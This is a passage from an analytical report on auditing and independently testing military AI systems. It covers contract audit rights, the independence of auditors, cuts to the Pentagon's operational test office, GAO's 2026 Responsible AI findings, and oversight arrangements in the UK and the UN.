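The contract should specify which kinds of access in the table above the auditor will have and how much notice the auditor must give, and it should bind subcontractors to the same terms. A general duty to "cooperate with audits" lets the supplier offer a presentation instead of the weights. Data rights should cover test results, field video, corrected labels and the system's output, and should include permission to share them with other agencies. The right to inspect the weights on the supplier's premises is enough for many tests, and it requires the supplier to give up less than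 the right to copy them would.

A notice period has to be longer than the test it is meant to allow time for. A buyer can run a regression test on recorded clips within a day of receiving an update, but a trial with analysts may take three weeks, so seven days' notice would be too short for the trial. Notice should also cover new features. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, has found that AI features reach aid agencies through updates to products they already own. One agency in the GAO study bought software to track building maintenance and received a chatbot it had not asked for. Neither case involved buying AI, so nothing would have prompted an audit. A contract for ordinary software can require that new AI features stay off until the customer switches them on.

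The supplier should also keep the tested version available for as long as the approval lasts, and keep a copy for investigators after that. If the supplier may go out of business or get into a dispute with its customer, a third party can hold the copy. An old version may contain security flaws, so the contract should let the supplier repair the surrounding software without replacing the model. The unit still has to test the repaired system.

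The buyer needs a copy of the logs that the contractor cannot alter, in a format that other software can read. A government that wants to keep its prompts secret from the contractor can store the logs itself and give access to an auditor with security clearance.

A duty to report incidents needs to define an incident, set a deadline and name who receives the report. "Serious failures" is too vague a definition, but an operator can recognise "any strike, arrest or patrol that relied on a wrong label". Both the supplier and the military should have to report, because the supplier may learn of a fault from another customer and the military may discover one that affects civilians elsewhere. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers. Unless such a bill becomes law, the contract has to create the duty.

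Suppliers may raise their prices or refuse when a buyer asks for audit rights. A large buyer can insist on its terms, as the Pentagon did in January 2026 when it ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. It could require audit rights the same way. But it also buys from AI companies through agreements that generally fall outside the federal purchasing regulations, including four in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each. These agreements give both sides more freedom to negotiate, but the Government Accountability Office has warned that they can reduce accountability and transparency.

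A peacekeeping mission has less bargaining power. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documents and test methods, so that companies can design for those requirements from the start. Several small buyers could adopt the same requirements, which would give a supplier more reason to meet them.

Good contract terms, such as a right to inspect the model's weights, help little if the buyer lacks the staff to apply them. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. A buyer in that position should budget for an outside tester when it signs the contract.

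## Who is independent enough to audit, and can a bad result stop deployment?

An outside tester who depends on the programme office for the next contract has a reason to avoid an unwelcome result. A manager who controls the budget can also make such a result less likely without asking anyone for a false figure, for example by cutting the night flights from a trial of the vehicle detector. The report on the remaining flights will be accurate but will leave out the conditions in which the detector was most likely to fail.

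Independence therefore depends on a few practical arrangements. The auditor should report to someone who is not responsible for delivering the system on schedule. A separate budget lets the auditor pay for trials that the programme manager would rather skip, and separate test data means the auditor does not have to rely on the developer's. The auditor also needs the power to publish, or at least to send an unedited report to people who can overrule the programme. If publishing the details would help an enemy, the auditor can send a secret report to the legislature instead.

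The organisation under audit should not be able to rewrite the criteria either. The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the department clarified in its January strategy that the term means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Under that definition, a project could come closer to Responsible AI by switching to a supplier without such policies, even if its system made as many mistakes as before.

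| Auditor | Separate from the programme? | Money and data | Can it publish? | Can it stop fielding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | No | Has both, and knows the system best | It chooses what to release | It can refuse to deliver |
| Programme office | No, and superiors judge it on delivery | Controls the budget, and the data if the contract allows | Rarely | It can delay, but has little reason to |
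| Operational test office | Outside the programme, inside the ministry | Own budget, and access to test sets the developer has not seen | Yes, with secret parts | No, it advises the officials who decide |
| National audit office | Outside the ministry | Own budget, but relies mostly on files and interviews | Yes | No, but the legislature can act on its report |
| Outside laboratory | Depends on who pays | Own experts, but the buyer must supply data and clearances | Only if the contract allows | No |

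The most independent auditors usually know least about the system. GAO works for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term, but its staff do not test drones in the field. A sensible arrangement is for the maker to test first, an operational tester to repeat the important trials with fresh data, and the audit office to check whether anyone acted on the results.

### The cuts at the US operational test office

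Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The services' test agencies run most of the trials. For programmes on its oversight list, the office approves the test plans and gives the Secretary and Congress its own assessment.

The Secretary can still shrink the office. War on the Rocks reports that Pete Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half in May 2025 and allowed seven days for the change. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, write that the restructuring cut the office's resources by 80 per cent. Both figures may be right, because the office's resources included support contractors as well as staff.

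The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, according to War on the Rocks. Each service's own test agency can still run trials of the dropped systems, but nobody outside the service will approve the test plans or give Congress a second opinion. The number of dropped programmes that use AI does not appear to be public.

### Waivers, and assurance without an owner

The Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth created in January 2026, can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The rule that testers must withhold their independent data from the developer comes from a department manual, so the board could presumably waive it. It could not waive the law requiring major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full production, but many AI tools fall outside that law because they are too small or enter service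 as additions to an existing platform.

Some waivers are reasonable. The War on the Rocks commentary criticises the Pentagon's testing capacity but calls the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue. Little is lost by skipping a check that another office has already done properly. An auditor should ask for a list of every waiver granted to a project and what evidence was lost as a result. If the board waived the user trial, for example, the approval should not rest on a claim that analysts catch the machine's mistakes.

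President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security made assurance one of four pillars and called for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and complies with the law. War on the Rocks points out that the memorandum named no office to do this work and directed no funding for it. The memorandum did order standardised testing methods and a reserve corps of outside technical experts, which could help if Congress pays for them. The Pentagon's Responsible AI office has taken on the job in practice, but it lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order as it was starting to build clearer test procedures.

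That office is also part of an organisation whose main purpose is to spread AI. The Pentagon's chief AI officer reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, but the post now comes under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* describes a memo of 9 January 2026 that made Michael the department's only chief technology officer. The memo also placed the AI office and the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after test ranges and facilities, among the organisations he leads.

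Having one leader may help a team get time on a test range. But the official responsible for getting technology to troops quickly then also oversees much of the capacity to show that it does not work. The operational test office is outside this group, which makes the cuts to it more serious.

### What the Super Intelligence Office changed

The Pentagon announced a new name for its AI office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. The change followed an executive order for agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In its release, as reproduced by Soldier Systems (2026), the department listed a new logo and web address and promised that existing programmes would continue without interruption, but it gave the office no new duty to audit.

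Earlier in the autumn, Trump formed a different body, the Super Intelligence Force. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, it coordinates federal work on AI under the Director of National Intelligence, and Michael is a member. The Vanguard USA also cites a Military.com report on Marine Corps guidance that keeps the rules on responsible use the same whatever the technology is called.

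### The GAO findings of October 2026

GAO's audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The auditors compared the projects with six "tenets" from a 2021 memo, which cover topics including governance, testing and the workforce. They also checked progress on a 2022 plan to put the tenets into practice.

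| Finding | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Project teams that had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 | June–August 2025 |
| Projects whose requirements did not align with the tenets | 4 of 10 | June–August 2025 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 of 10 | June–August 2025 |
| Responsible AI posts filled | 3 of 10 | February 2026 |
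| Actions in the 2022 plan still incomplete | 29 of 64 | April 2026 |

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that all ten projects had taken at least one step on governance, and that seven officials expected continuous monitoring. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to. But the council that coordinates Responsible AI across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organisations said more collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that gap.

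GAO cautioned that the ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true total was probably higher. Even if the auditors had chosen the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share from 12 to 74 per cent. The survey does show that some projects have such gaps, including projects in the main services, which is enough to refute a claim that every project follows the tenets.

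Every system used in war has some operational risk, so a team that reports none may not have looked. The six teams that had identified risks are therefore not necessarily the worst. The answers about requirements and monitoring are more worrying, because testers need requirements to test against, and without monitoring nobody can detect a decline in the system.

These were officials' answers about their own projects, and GAO did not test the systems. Officials answered before the January 2026 strategy, so the survey can't show whether the push for speed helped or hurt. Bot Mutiny relays two answers that would matter to any auditor. The Marine Corps said it could not use Responsible AI tools on its classified systems, and the Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models.

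GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both, though officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation. Neither change had happened by 22 October, KJZZ reports, but eight days is too short a time to judge.

The department's response to earlier advice is more informative. GAO lists its recommendation on AI workforce planning as only partly carried out, although the department sent a corrective plan in August 2024. The tenets also carry limited weight. Alissa Czyz, who directed the October review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction.

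GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations, which Congress can do by law or through the budget. Three Democratic senators, including Jack Reed and Mark Warner, put pressure on officials in a nonbinding letter of 21 September. In the letter, quoted by Military Times, they worried that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance.

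### The case for speed

If a working roadside-bomb detector is held back until testers finish their report, soldiers may die in convoys it would have warned. Early users also find faults that no test plan anticipated, so developers can correct them sooner. In a speech in January, Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles of months and years "unacceptable".

Suppose a bomb detector would prevent four casualties a month if it works. But it has a one-in-five chance of having a fault that makes crews less alert, so that they miss bombs they would otherwise have seen, causing ten extra casualties a month. A three-month test would certainly reveal the fault.

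Fielding the detector immediately prevents an expected 0.8 × 4 × 3, or 9.6, casualties during those three months. It also causes an expected 0.2 × 10, or two, casualties in every month that the fault goes unnoticed. The two choices are equal if users take 4.8 months to notice the fault. If they notice within a month, fielding early results in at least 7.6 fewer expected casualties. If they take a year, testing first results in 14.4 fewer.

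The case for fielding a system early therefore depends largely on how quickly users would discover a fault on their own. They notice a frozen screen at once, but they may never learn that a detector mislabelled a farmer's pickup as military, because often nobody investigates who was in it. That case is strong for systems whose mistakes are obvious and easy to reverse, such as a program that drafts supply requests, and weak for targeting systems.

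### The case for independent testing

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, the last two directors of the operational test office before the cuts, accept that development has to be faster and want testers to use more automation and simulation. But they object to dismissing experienced testers before those tools are reliable enough to replace them.

They argue that a polished demonstration or a contractor's report can make a seriously flawed weapon look ready, and that independent tests have repeatedly exposed flaws others missed. They also worry about failures between systems, such as a drone that cannot connect to a particular network under certain conditions. Finding such a fault requires someone with authority over the whole trial.

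Schmidt and Guertin also claim that testing can speed up adoption, because commanders hesitate to use a system whose limits they don't know. That is plausible, but Maven is a counterexample. Its use spread widely even though human analysts clearly outperformed it in the latest public comparison, from 2024. Commanders may adopt an unproven system if it saves enough work, or they may trust it too much. Schmidt and Guertin mention over-trust too, and in a targeting system it is more dangerous than hesitation.

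They are defending an office they used to run. GAO has no such stake and came to a similar view in its review of weapons testing. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO compared Pentagon policy with the methods of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly and collect users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. It rejected one, which would have required the Navy to include continuing user input in its test plans.

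This evidence suggests that the order of work causes much of the delay. A tester who joins at the prototype stage may find a fault a year earlier than one who first sees the detector a month before fielding and can then only delay fielding. Removing rules has not guaranteed speed. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, despite having a board to waive requirements.

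### What happens after a bad result

US law requires a major weapons programme to complete operational testing, and the test office to report on it, before full production. The weapon does not have to pass, so an official can approve full production even if the office reports that the weapon is ineffective, though Congress also receives the report.

Officials have cancelled programmes because of test results. In August 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun whose computer sorted radar contacts and ranked the threats for its crew. The Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it. Weinberger said that operational tests had shown only marginal improvements over existing weapons, which did not justify the further cost. The decision was still his, and he might have decided differently on the same results if the gun had been cheaper or the threat more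 urgent.

The opposite happened with the US system for shooting down long-range missiles. An interceptor failed to hit its target in a test on 11 December 2002. Six days later President George W. Bush announced that the United States would deploy the system, starting in 2004. Supporters argued that a limited defence was better than none and that engineers could improve it in service. Neither system used machine learning, but officials face the same choice with an AI system that does badly in a test.

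Maven is a less clear case. Its 2024 result compared the system with analysts. No public document sets a pass mark that it missed, so officials could expand its use without overruling a test.

Giving testers a veto would solve this problem, but it would tend to make them too cautious. People will blame a tester who approves a system that kills civilians, but seldom one who delays a system that would have saved a patrol. Programme managers face the opposite incentives.

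A better rule might set the minimum before the trial and require a named official to explain in writing any decision to field a system that falls short. If the minimum is 85 per cent recall and the detector achieves 78, the official could still approve it as a prompt for analysts, forbid strikes based on it, and send the explanation to Congress. The unit would still have the detector, but the bad result would restrict how the unit could use it.

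### Oversight in Britain and the United Nations

The UK Ministry of Defence relies mainly on its own organisations to assure their AI, through annual statements from their boards to a senior official. The National Audit Office is outside the ministry and reports to Parliament. Like GAO, it can criticise a project but not halt it.

An outside adviser may not be independent enough to audit a military system. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and that the people working on it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. He also found that QinetiQ had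 failed to do its job as independent adviser.

The ministry responded in 2010 by creating the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the units that fly and maintain aircraft. The ministry does not appear to have an equivalent regulator for AI models. A reviewer of a detector's assurance case could repeat QinetiQ's mistake by checking that each claim has an accompanying document but not whether the document supports it.

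The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) has considerable formal independence. The Secretary-General can comment on its reports to the General Assembly but cannot change them. OIOS can recommend that a mission stop using a forecasting program but cannot order it to. Its recent evaluation of digital projects left out peacekeeping missions, and its auditors would need outside help to test a model. Until OIOS or someone else can do that work, the officials who want a tool for a mission will probably also decide whether it has been tested well enough.
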